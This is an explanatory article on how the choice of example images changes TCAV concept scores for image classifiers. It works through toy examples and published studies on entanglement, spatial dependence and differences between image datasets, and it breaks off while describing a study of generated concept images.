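# How the choice of example images changes TCAV concept scores, and how to test for consistency across image sources

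## How TCAV turns a set of images into a score

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how strongly an image classifier's prediction depends on a concept that a person can name, such as "red" or "striped". The person supplies example images of the concept, and TCAV returns a number between 0 and 1 for a chosen class, such as "fire engine" or "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV as an alternative to saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to the classification of a single image. A saliency map may highlight the side of a fire engine without showing whether the colour or the shape mattered. TCAV covers a whole class, requires no retraining of the classifier, and works for concepts that nobody labelled in the training data.

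TCAV is convenient because users can supply example images of a concept instead of writing a definition. Two people who both mean "red" may well choose different images, so it matters exactly how TCAV uses them to compute the score.

### What happens inside a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs one number per class, with higher numbers for classes that fit the picture better. These numbers, before they are converted into probabilities, are called logits. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks. Their rules are not written by hand but come from a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs match the labels on a collection of example pictures.

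A network computes its output in layers. The first layer works on the pixels, and each later layer works on the numbers that the previous one produced. The numbers a layer produces for a picture are the layer's activations. If there are *m* activations, they can serve as the coordinates of a point in *m*-dimensional space that represents the picture. In image networks, the activations usually form a grid with several numbers (channels) at each position, and Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into a single list of width × height × channels numbers.

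If one of a picture's activations at a layer is raised by a tiny amount, the output for "fire engine" rises or falls at some rate. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each activation in the layer. It gives the direction in activation space in which the class output rises fastest. The gradient is local, meaning that it describes tiny changes around one picture, and another picture of the same class will generally have a different gradient.

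### From two sets of images to a direction

TCAV starts with a set of images that define the concept, often a few dozen photographs. Kim and colleagues let the user pick them by hand or take them from a dataset that already labels the concept. For their test of the "dumbbell" class, they collected 30 pictures per concept with an image search engine. *Show cases Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset*, a tutorial for the open-source explanation library Captum, uses 120 images for the "striped" concept. They come from Broden, a collection of pictures with concept labels. A typical Broden concept has about 50 images, according to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. Li recommends more than 50 in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method.

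The next step is to choose comparison images, which represent the absence of the concept and are usually random photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau draw them uniformly from the classifier's training set. The Captum tutorial samples them from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and instructs users to keep them distinct from both the concept images and the zebra pictures under study.

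The user then runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations, so that each image becomes a point in the same space. Next, the user trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the *m*-dimensional equivalent of a straight line in two dimensions. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the normal to this boundary, a vector at right angles to it that points towards the side of the concept images. Kim and colleagues scale it to length 1.

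The linear classifier rarely separates the two sets of activations perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that these classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy, and it restricts its analysis to CAVs with at least 90% on held-out images. Accuracy is worth recording because, as *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains, it shows whether the network encodes the concept, while the TCAV score concerns whether the network uses the concept for its prediction. For example, a layer can encode redness clearly even if the network doesn't use it to predict "zebra".

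There is also some choice in how to find the direction. Wenkmann and Garreau note that the original implementation defaults to a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides, and that the official code also offers logistic regression. A third option skips the boundary altogether and subtracts the average activations of the comparison images from those of the concept images:

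$$v \propto \bar a_{\text{concept}} - \bar a_{\text{comparison}}$$

These options can produce different CAVs from the same images. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating Neural Space* that a classifier optimised for separation will exploit anything in the activations that helps, including signals unrelated to the concept. In one of their two-dimensional toy experiments, the concept lies along the horizontal axis and they add noise along a slanted line. The linear classifier's normal tilts away from the horizontal because the points spread out less along the tilted direction and so separate more cleanly, while the difference of means stays on the axis. A comparison between image sets therefore only makes sense if the classifier stays the same.

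### From a direction to a score

Some notation helps here. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit of class $k$. With $v_C^l$ as the CAV for concept $C$, Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of one image as

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

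The middle expression is the directional derivative, which is the change in the class output when the image's activations move a tiny step along the CAV, divided by the size of the step. The right-hand side shows how to compute it in practice, by multiplying the gradient entry by entry with the CAV and adding up the products. Li points out that the sign depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV. The sensitivity is positive when the angle is under 90 degrees, meaning that moving towards the concept raises the class output, and negative when it is over 90 degrees.

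Anyone who reimplements this should check the sign convention. According to a comment in Kim and colleagues' code, reproduced in the PyTorch forum post *Gradient of activation arrays*, the code's gradient points in the direction that *decreases* the probability of the class, so the code counts negative products. With an ordinary gradient of the logit, positive products should be counted instead. Mixing up the two conventions turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1.

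The last step runs over the class images, which Kim and colleagues write as $X_k$:

$$\text{TCAV}_{Q_{C,k,l}} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

The TCAV score is the share of class images with positive conceptual sensitivity. A score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step along the striped direction raises the zebra output for 80% of the zebra images. It does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision. Wenkmann and Garreau interpret a score close to 1 as the concept shifting the classification towards the class, a low score as a strong negative effect, and a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect.

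A high score does not necessarily mean that the sensitivities are large, because the score depends only on their signs. Schnoor and colleagues rewrite the formula as an average of ones and zeros. A sensitivity of 0.001 therefore counts as much as a sensitivity of 10, and one that drifts from just above zero to just below it changes from a one to a zero. The Captum tutorial prints both the share of positive signs and a magnitude. At one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, "striped" has a score of 1.00 against each of two random sets, but the magnitude is 2.20 against the first and 1.08 against the second. (The tutorial uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points, in place of the plain gradient.) Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a metric that takes magnitude into account.

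The choice of layer can also restrict the score for a single CAV to exactly 0 or 1. This happens when the network has no non-linear step after the chosen layer. The gradient then depends only on the network's fixed weights, so every class image has the same gradient and therefore the same sensitivity. Nicolson and colleagues note this problem and leave out such layers.

### A two-dimensional illustration

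As an invented example, suppose a layer has only two activations (real layers have thousands). The first tracks how red a picture is, and the second tracks how much it looks like a vehicle. A user defines "red" with flat red patches, whose activations average (2, 0). The comparison images average (0, 0). The difference of means is (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the CAV (1, 0).

The class images are five pictures of fire engines. The dot product with (1, 0) simply picks out the first entry of each gradient:

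| Fire-engine image | Gradient of the class output | Sensitivity along (1, 0) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.4 | yes |
| B | (−0.3, 0.9) | −0.3 | no |
| C | (−0.2, 0.8) | −0.2 | no |
| D | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.1 | yes |
| E | (−0.1, 0.5) | −0.1 | no |

Two of the five are positive, so the TCAV score for "red" is 2/5 = 0.4. Taken at face value, this score means that red counts slightly against the classifier recognising an image as a fire engine.

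The score of 0.4 is fragile. Image E has a sensitivity of −0.1, and a small change to +0.1 would raise the score to 0.6, on the other side of the neutral point. The average sensitivity over the five images is −0.02, which is close to zero. The second entry of every gradient is also large and positive, so this network responds strongly to whatever makes an image look like a vehicle. That response doesn't affect the score because the CAV's second entry is zero, since the flat patches and comparison images happened to have the same average on the vehicle axis.

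### Relative TCAV

In standard TCAV, the comparison images show a mixture of subjects. Kim and colleagues also describe relative TCAV, in which the comparison images show related concepts. To test stripes, for example, the user trains the linear classifier to separate striped images from a pooled set of dotted and meshed ones. Kim and colleagues use this method because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often yield CAVs that point in fairly similar directions, and contrasting the concepts directly brings out their differences.

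Changing the comparison images changes what the score measures. With random comparison images, the CAV for "red" points from pictures in general towards red pictures. With green, blue and yellow patches as the comparison, it points from other colours towards red, and the linear classifier can't use features that all the patches share to tell them apart. A class could easily score high on one version and near 0.5 on the other without contradiction. Kim and colleagues' published fire-engine result, in which red matters most among the colours, uses the relative version. The Captum tutorial similarly trains a single classifier on striped, zigzagged and dotted images, and "striped" scores well above the other two textures for zebras at all three layers it examines.

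### The original significance test

A linear classifier will find a boundary between almost any two sets of pictures. Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen set of "concept" images therefore produces a CAV and a TCAV score. To filter out such chance results, they train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and compute a TCAV score for each run. They then run a two-sided t-test on these scores and count the concept as significantly related to the class if the test rejects a mean of 0.5. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold when a researcher tests several hypotheses, and require $p < \alpha/m$ with $m = 2$, or $p < 0.025$ at the conventional α of 0.05.

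In their experiments, the test filtered out the "dotted" concept for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, despite its high score. But the test is fairly easy to pass. Li reproduces an example from the official code in which "zigzagged" passes for zebras along with "striped", using ten random sets of 50 images. With 500 runs, even a trivial departure from 0.5 becomes statistically significant. For example, if the scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10 (invented figures again), the t-statistic would be about 4.5.

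Later users have replaced the reference point of 0.5 with the scores of random CAVs, which are trained to separate one random set of images from another. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and make this comparison using Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances, with a threshold of 0.01. They find that the random CAVs' mean score is often very close to 0.5, so the two reference points should lead to the same verdict in many cases. Li also recommends comparing against random CAVs, with at least ten random sets. Wenkmann and Garreau examine in detail how many runs are enough.

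In these versions of the test, each run redraws the comparison images and keeps the concept images fixed. Nicolson and colleagues state this explicitly, Li makes it a step of the procedure, and Wenkmann and Garreau treat the concept images as fixed points in their mathematics. Schnoor and colleagues are an exception because they model the concept images as a random sample too, but they draw that sample from a single distribution, which would correspond to taking more pictures from the same source. A tiny p-value therefore shows that the score is stable when the comparison images change. In the invented example, all 500 runs would use the same flat red patches, so the test would not show what score photographs of red cars or red apples would have given.

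The user chooses three sets of images, and each can affect the score. The CAV points away from the comparison images and toward the concept images. The standard procedure keeps the concept images fixed, and its significance test redraws only the comparison images. The class images supply the gradients, and their number is the score's denominator. Without fire engines B and C from the table, the same network and CAV would give "red" a score of 2/3 instead of 2/5.

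## Why two sets of images of the same concept can give different scores

In the two-dimensional illustration, a user defined "red" with flat red patches and got a TCAV score of 0.4 for fire engines. Suppose a second user uses the same network and the same five fire-engine pictures but defines "red" with photographs of red vehicles (the figures are still invented). These photographs are as red as the patches, so their first activation also averages 2. They look like vehicles, so their second activation averages 2 instead of 0. The comparison images stay at (0, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 2). Scaling this to length 1 gives the new CAV, (0.71, 0.71).

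| Fire-engine image | Gradient of the class output | Sensitivity with flat patches, CAV (1, 0) | Sensitivity with vehicle photographs, CAV (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | (−0.3, 0.9) | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | (−0.2, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| D | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| E | (−0.1, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.3 |

All five sensitivities are now positive, and the score rises from 0.4 to 1.0. The first user would conclude that red counts slightly against a fire engine, and the second that red counts toward one in every picture. The network and its gradients are the same in both cases. The whole increase comes from the second entry of each gradient, the response to looking like a vehicle, which the first CAV multiplied by zero.

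The standard significance test keeps the concept images fixed, so it probably would not show either user that their score depends on their choice of images. Both could get a tiny p-value, one for a mean score below 0.5 and the other for a mean score above it.

The score can reach its maximum when only some of the concept images show vehicles. If a share *p* of the images are vehicle photographs and the rest are flat patches, the average is (2, 2*p*). The score rises to 0.6 once *p* passes 20%, to 0.8 past 25%, and to 1.0 past one third. A user who collects 50 pictures of "red things" gets the maximum score if 17 of them happen to show vehicles.

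### The linear classifier uses every difference between the sets

The linear classifier receives each image's activations and a label, "concept" or "comparison". The labels don't specify that the intended concept is colour. Any feature that is more common in one set than in the other helps to separate them, so it can enter the CAV. The feature may be an object, a background such as grass or sky, or an aspect of the image's style, such as the white backdrop of a catalogue photograph.

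The CAV depends on the difference between the concept images and the comparison images. The second user's CAV had a vehicle component because the comparison images, on average, looked less like vehicles than the concept images did. If the comparison images had shown vehicles of other colours, with an average of (0, 2), the difference of means would have been (2, 0) and the score would again have been 0.4.

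Ordinary labelled collections contain many concepts that tend to appear with something else. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for a range of concepts in the image classifier ResNet-50 and compared their directions. The CAVs closest to "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the "hedge" concept images show a hedge beside a path or a road, which would explain why its CAV is close to the one for "sidewalk". *E-TCAV* (2026) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of labelled face photographs, in which about 99.35% of the people with blonde hair wear no necktie. A random set of "blonde" pictures from CelebA will therefore show almost no neckties. How much this affects the CAV depends on how many neckties the comparison images show.

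### Entanglement

Nicolson and colleagues use the term entanglement for a CAV that carries a second concept along with the one in its label. Let $v_{c_1}$ be the CAV for concept $c_1$, and let $a^+_{c_2}$ and $a^-_{c_2}$ be the activations of images with and without another concept $c_2$. The CAV is entangled with $c_2$ if

$$a^+_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1} > a^-_{c_2} \cdot v_{c_1}$$

for every such pair of images. In other words, if one lines up the pictures by how far they lie along the "red" CAV, every picture with a triangle comes ahead of every picture without one. That is a strict condition, and noisy activations will rarely meet it exactly.

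In practice, Nicolson and colleagues compare CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. They average this similarity over pairs of CAVs from different runs. In the invented example, the cosine similarity with a pure vehicle direction (0, 1) is 0 for the flat-patch CAV and 0.71 for the CAV from vehicle photographs.

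A similarity matrix can show that two concepts share a direction, but judging whether a TCAV score is wrong requires knowing what the network relies on. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built Elements, a dataset of synthetic pictures with four small objects each. In its simple version, each object is red, green or blue, has one of four shapes, and is solid, spotted or striped. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", and one picture can belong to several classes. A network must distinguish all the combinations to classify accurately, so the researchers know which concepts should matter to each class.

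They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the dataset, which differ only in how red and triangles go together:

- In E1, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In E2, only triangles can be red, though triangles can also have other colours.
- In E3, all triangles are red and all red objects are triangles.

The "red" and "triangle" CAVs were more similar when the two concepts were more strongly associated in the data. Nicolson and colleagues found no positive similarity in E1 and a small one in E2. In E3, it was close to the similarity between different CAVs for the same concept.

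Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and triangles. In E1, only those two concepts had high scores across several layers, but in E2 "red" had a high score too. Striped triangles appear in 2,374 of the 5,000 test pictures, and the network classified all of these correctly. They conclude from this that the network probably doesn't use red to recognise the class, and they attribute the high score for "red" to the overlap between the two CAVs.

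The conclusion is plausible, but perfect accuracy doesn't quite prove it. Perfect accuracy does rule out a network that needs red to recognize a triangle. However, every red object in E2 is a triangle, so redness is valid evidence for a triangle. A network could give it some weight and still classify every blue and green triangle correctly.

The concept images for "red" contain four red objects whose shapes and textures are drawn at random from those the dataset allows. In E2 the only shape allowed is the triangle, so every "red" image is also an image of triangles. This complicates comparing image sources, because the network's training data and the concept images changed together. The "red" CAV may reflect the triangles in the concept images, or the network may have learned to represent red and triangles in similar directions, or both.

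A comparison of sources keeps the network fixed, and one experiment from 2026 does the same. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, pasted artificial timestamps onto skin photographs and gave them to a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen a timestamp in training. The classifier had learned to rely on another artefact, a microscope lens. Across a series of test datasets, the researchers varied how often the two artefacts appeared together, from a correlation of 0.32 to one of 0.95. Because the network couldn't have learned to use timestamps, their importance should have been zero throughout. With standard CAVs, the timestamp's share of the total importance of 18 concepts swung between 0.5% and 11%, where an even split would give each concept 5.6%. (This share is a different quantity from a TCAV score.)

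A concept the network never learned can therefore look important, and how important it looks depends on the images. But the CAV result rose and fell between neighbouring datasets instead of rising steadily with the correlation. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the general instability of CAVs, so the experiment doesn't show that the accompanying artefact caused all of the variation.

Entanglement can also be negative. In Elements, the "red" CAV tended to point away from the "green" and "blue" ones because an object can have only one colour. The "red" CAV therefore represents "red, and not green or blue", so a class can score high on "red" partly because green lowers its output. The effect was weaker in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours. Nicolson and colleagues doubt that such neat groupings will appear in natural photographs.

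### Where the concept appears in the picture

Two sets of images can show the same objects against the same backgrounds and still give different CAVs if the concept appears in different parts of the images. This happens because flattening a layer's grid of activations represents stripes at the top left and stripes at the bottom right with separate coordinates, and the linear classifier can give those coordinates different weights.

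In a small invented example, a layer has one channel for redness and two positions, left and right. Concept images with red on the left give the CAV (1, 0), and images with red on the right give (0, 1). If a class image has the gradient (0.3, −0.1), its sensitivity to "red" is positive with the first set and negative with the second.

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if it lies closer to the activations of images with the concept in one location than to those of images with it in another. To see this in practice, they fold the CAV back into the shape of the grid and compute its length at each position:

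$$S_{h,w} = \sqrt{\sum_{d} v_{h,w,d}^2}$$

Here $h$ and $w$ give the position and $d$ runs over the channels. Where this length is near zero, the gradient at that position contributes almost nothing to the conceptual sensitivity, even if the gradient is large.

One study made location-specific concept images in two ways. In Elements images, it placed the concept in only one part of the picture, and in ImageNet photographs, it greyed out either the middle or the edges. The resulting CAV maps followed the location of the concept. When the images had no preferred location, individual CAVs had patchy maps, which became uniform only when averaged over many runs. A CAV from a single run can therefore depend on location by chance, even when the concept images have no such bias.

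The scores also changed. For a special class, "striped triangles on the left", the concepts "striped", "triangle", "striped left" and "triangle left" all had high scores, while the scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. This difference is correct because the class depends on location. Nicolson and colleagues also found ImageNet classes, including the anemone fish, for which a concept's score fell on opposite sides of the random baseline depending on whether its CAV came from the middle or the edges of the pictures. In a preliminary test with a vision transformer, a network that works on image patches, the scores also varied with location, but much less than in ResNet-50.

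Many image sources have a typical composition. For example, product photographs centre the object and street scenes show cars in the lower half of the frame, so changing the source can unintentionally change where the concept appears.

### Why a high accuracy does not settle the matter

Researchers usually check the quality of a CAV by measuring its linear classifier's accuracy on held-out images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether this accuracy shows that the CAV captures the intended concept. They used a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from the Broden collection, such as "car", "dog" and "building". For each concept, they trained the classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, and tested it on 100 of each.

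The linear classifier separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. But the layer has far more activations than there were training images, so many different boundaries would separate them perfectly, and the training images alone can't determine which boundary corresponds to the concept.

To find out how much of the accuracy came from accompaniments, the researchers trained a second linear classifier for each concept without showing it the concept at all. For "horse", the procedure went as follows:

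1. They trained an ordinary linear classifier on pictures with and without horses.
2. They ran it on further pictures without horses and collected those it wrongly classified as horses.
3. They trained a new linear classifier with these false positives in the role of the concept images.
4. They tested both on the same held-out pictures, with and without horses.

Averaged over all concepts, the ordinary linear classifiers were right 81% of the time and the ones trained on false positives 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same rooms. Synthetic images generated to match the "car" CAV showed pieces of road and vegetation.

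The 0.62 calls for some caution because the false positives were chosen for lying on the concept side of the first boundary. A CAV trained on them will therefore point partly the same way as the first CAV, whatever that one represents. Some of the false positives may also share real features with the concept. Those for "dog", for instance, suggested that features of living animals in general were important. The 74% accuracy is harder to discount, because a user who saw only that number would have no reason to suspect that none of the concept images showed the concept.

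Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measurement to replace plain accuracy as evidence of alignment, the degree to which a CAV captures the intended concept. The simplest, "hard accuracy", tests the CAV on pictures that keep the object but replace the background with a random image that doesn't contain the concept. A CAV that relies on pasture to detect horses will fail when the horse appears against a different background.

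The segmentation score asks which part of the picture the evidence comes from. The output of a linear classifier is a sum, so one can split it exactly into contributions from each position:

$$\phi_{h,w} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{d} v_{h,w,d}\, a_{h,w,d}$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations, $b$ for the linear classifier's constant term, and $H$ and $W$ for the height and width of the grid. The score is the share of positive contributions that falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the object, averaged over the images.

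Augmentation robustness measures how much a harmless edit, such as mirroring the picture, moves its activations along the CAV. If $\Delta a_i$ is the change in the activations of image $i$, then

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta a_i|}{\lVert \Delta a_i \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the change is at right angles to the CAV, and 0 means the change is parallel to it. Two arbitrary directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so values close to 1 are easy to get. The measure is therefore more useful for ranking CAVs than for deciding whether a single CAV is acceptable.

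The following averages come from CAVs trained on 50 images with the concept. The "pooled" variant ignores position, and the segmentation method trains the CAV to match the object outlines.

| How the CAV was found | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Share of positive evidence on the object | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
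| Linear classifier, pooled | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Segmentation | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary linear classifier's accuracy dropped from 83% to 55%, not far above guessing. Some of that drop may come from the editing, because an object pasted onto an unrelated scene looks unlike a normal photograph. The segmentation CAVs lost only four points on the same edited pictures, which suggests the loss of the original backgrounds explains a good part of the drop. The 16% share is harder to judge, since the objects could cover as little as 1% of a picture.

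The difference of means did slightly worse than the linear classifier on all four measures. This is compatible with the finding by Pahde and colleagues that the difference of means is less affected by noise, because noise tends to cancel out in an average, while grass that appears in nearly every horse picture does not. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give the example of a feature present in 99 of 100 concept images, where the single exception barely reduces the feature's influence on the average. A linear classifier can adjust to the exceptions, and in their tests it kept improving with more training images while the difference of means did not.

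### What pooling changed in the TCAV scores

The pooled variant sums each channel over all positions before training, so the CAV has one weight per channel and cannot depend on where the stripes appear.

To see the effect on TCAV, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues scored the concept "dog" against all 1,000 ImageNet classes, of which 117 are dog breeds. They calculated the share of positive sensitivities over pictures of dogs instead of pictures of each class, and used the predicted probability instead of the logit, so their scores are not directly comparable with standard TCAV scores. Without pooling, the dog breeds scored about 70% and most other classes scored about 50%. The different methods of finding the CAV gave the same pattern, but their scores differed by a roughly constant amount.

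With pooling, the shift disappeared and the methods gave very similar scores. The scores also moved closer to 50% overall, and the smaller peaks for related classes, such as primates, shrank. The researchers regard this as an improvement because they assume an irrelevant concept should score about 50%. But they tested only one concept here, and nobody knows the correct "dog" score for a monkey class. Pooling also leaves most accompaniments, such as grass, in place because summing over all positions doesn't remove them. In the table, pooling raised accuracy on new backgrounds by only two points.

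### Three reasons why sources can disagree

Some of the difference in scores between two sets of images is due to chance. Two draws of 50 pictures from the same collection will give slightly different CAVs, and Schnoor and colleagues model this variation. Changing the source can add systematic differences. These have three causes, each of which leads to a different conclusion.

One reason is that the images can show different things under the same name. "Red" covers scarlet paint, brick and dark wine, and a layer may represent them in somewhat different directions. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the Elements experiments, lists a related limitation of CAVs: they treat every example as either containing the concept or not, which works badly for concepts that vary by degree. Even a solid object like a car has several aspects.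 Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the linear classifier's "car" CAV responded to wheels and the segmentation CAV to shiny metal, although both came from the same concept. If two sources differ in this way, both scores may be right, and the user has to decide which version of the concept they were asking about.

The two sets may also show the same concept with different accompanying features, as with the red vehicles, the hedges beside roads and the red triangles. The concept's usual position in the frame is another such feature. When these features differ, at least one of the scores partly measures something other than the concept. If an accompanying feature is the cause, changing it while leaving the concept alone should change the score.

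The remaining cause is that one set of images lies far from anything in the network's training data. The illustration assumed that the network places flat red patches at (2, 0), neutral on the vehicle axis, but training on photographs doesn't guarantee this. If the network instead placed them at (2, −1), because a plain rectangle looks even less like a vehicle than the average photograph does, all five fire engines would have negative sensitivities, and the score for "red" would be 0 instead of 0.4. The gradients still come from ordinary photographs of fire engines, so TCAV measures the effect of moving a fire engine a small step in the direction that leads from photographs to flat patches. That step may have little to do with making the fire engine redder.

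Geirhos and others (2023), cited by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, found that convolutional networks process synthetic images differently from natural ones. Those synthetic images were optimised to produce strong activations, so the finding may not apply to colour patches or to the output of a modern image generator.

Real image sources usually differ in more than one of these ways, and removing one difference can introduce another. For example, cutting the red cars out of their street scenes and placing them on plain grey removes the road and sky, but it also produces images unlike most of the network's training images.

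## What happened when researchers changed the source of the concept images

Two groups of researchers have swapped the source of the concept images. One compared two collections of labelled photographs, and the other compared photographs with pictures from image generators. Both found that the CAVs changed a great deal. The effect on TCAV scores is harder to establish, partly because the first group compared only the CAVs.

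### Two photograph collections and one network

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They studied a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, that sorts photographs into the 365 scene categories of the Places365 dataset, such as bedrooms and corn fields. They explained this same network using two parts of the Broden collection, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), which both label the objects and parts in each picture.

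For the TCAV comparison, the researchers chose 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images. All of them are objects or parts of a scene, so the study has no results for colours or textures. For each concept, they trained one linear classifier on ADE20k and one on Pascal, using the activations of the network's penultimate layer, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two CAVs. They also measured each classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it (50% for guessing).

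The supplement of Ramaswamy and colleagues lists all 32 concepts. These seven show the range:

| Concept | AUC on ADE20k | AUC on Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2% | 92.1% | 0.253 |
| Car | 96.9% | 90.3% | 0.147 |
| Water | 95.2% | 94.6% | 0.078 |
| Chair | 90.5% | 89.6% | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 95.9% | 91.2% | −0.009 |
| Rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.024 |

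The paper's text gives the average similarity as 0.078, while one of its figures gives 0.087. The 32 values in the supplement have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the text probably reports the median. A cosine similarity of 0.0875 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees between two CAVs. The penultimate layer of a ResNet18 has 512 activations, and the similarity between two random directions in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The two CAVs for a concept were therefore, on average, only slightly more similar than two random directions.

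Both "sofa" classifiers had a high AUC on their own dataset, yet their CAVs were nearly at right angles, so a high AUC did not guarantee that CAVs from different image sources would be similar.

The design leaves it unclear how much of this disagreement is due to the concept images. The comparison images changed too, because a classifier trained on Pascal contrasts Pascal sofas with other Pascal pictures. There is also no similarity figure for two CAVs from the same dataset. If logistic regression on two halves of ADE20k gave a similarity of 0.9, the source would explain nearly all of the disagreement, but if it gave 0.2, most of it would come from the instability of the classifier.

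The researchers did not compute TCAV scores. No non-linear step follows the penultimate layer, so the TCAV score for a single CAV there could only have been 0 or 1.

The example at the start of the paper, which looks more dramatic, comes from a method other than TCAV. With ADE20k, the explanation for the class "arena/hockey" consisted of grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, and with Pascal it consisted of plaything and road. The researchers got these lists from a regression they call the Baseline, which predicts the network's output from each picture's concept labels and uses no activations. It can only choose among the concepts that a dataset labels, so a difference in labelling can change the list. TCAV avoids that kind of disagreement because the user names the concept in advance.

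A third method in the paper, NetDissect, labels single neurons with the concept that activates them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets according to the paper, and 69 according to the supplement. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. These results show that the problem isn't limited to TCAV, but they don't measure how much the choice of dataset changes a TCAV score.

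### The advice to match the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a concept dataset whose distribution resembles that of the model's training data. They support this by showing how their two datasets differ. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room, while ADE20k shows whole bedrooms. The researchers suspect that such differences explain the low similarities. Differences in frequency can't explain the low similarity for some concepts. Chairs are nearly as common in Pascal (13.5%) as in ADE20k (16.7%), yet the similarity for "chair" was only 0.034.

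They also tried to measure how close each dataset is to Places365. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on each dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. If a dataset closely resembled the training data, the new layer should behave much like the old one. The new layer matched 75.7% of the original predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. A similar check of a bird classifier, using pictures from the collection it was trained on, gave 89.3%.

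This is decent evidence that ADE20k is closer to the training data, but not that the ADE20k CAVs are better, because nobody knew the correct direction for "sofa" or the correct score for any class. Testing the advice would require a network whose reliance on a concept is known, and several image sources that resemble its training data to different degrees.

There is still a good argument for matching concept images to the training data, because images that lie far from that data are one cause of disagreement between sources. But matching doesn't remove other features that appear alongside the concept, and it may make that problem worse. If most hedges in the training data stand beside a road, a well-matched set of hedge pictures will show roads too.

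Ramaswamy and colleagues admit that the advice is hard to follow because few datasets have concept labels. They also tested TCAV with only one network and one pair of datasets.

### Photographs and generated images

If generated images can stand in for photographs, they would remove the shortage of labelled pictures. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 41 concepts. The researchers collected 3,860 real images from texture and materials datasets, ImageNet and web searches. They had three generators, Flux 1.1 Schnell, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, make 200 pictures of each concept.

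The prompts were fixed templates with a gap for the concept's name. The texture template specified a realistic close-up with the concept filling the frame, and the object template specified a realistic photo in a natural setting. A natural setting adds features other than the concept to the image, so the prompt's wording partly defines a generated source.

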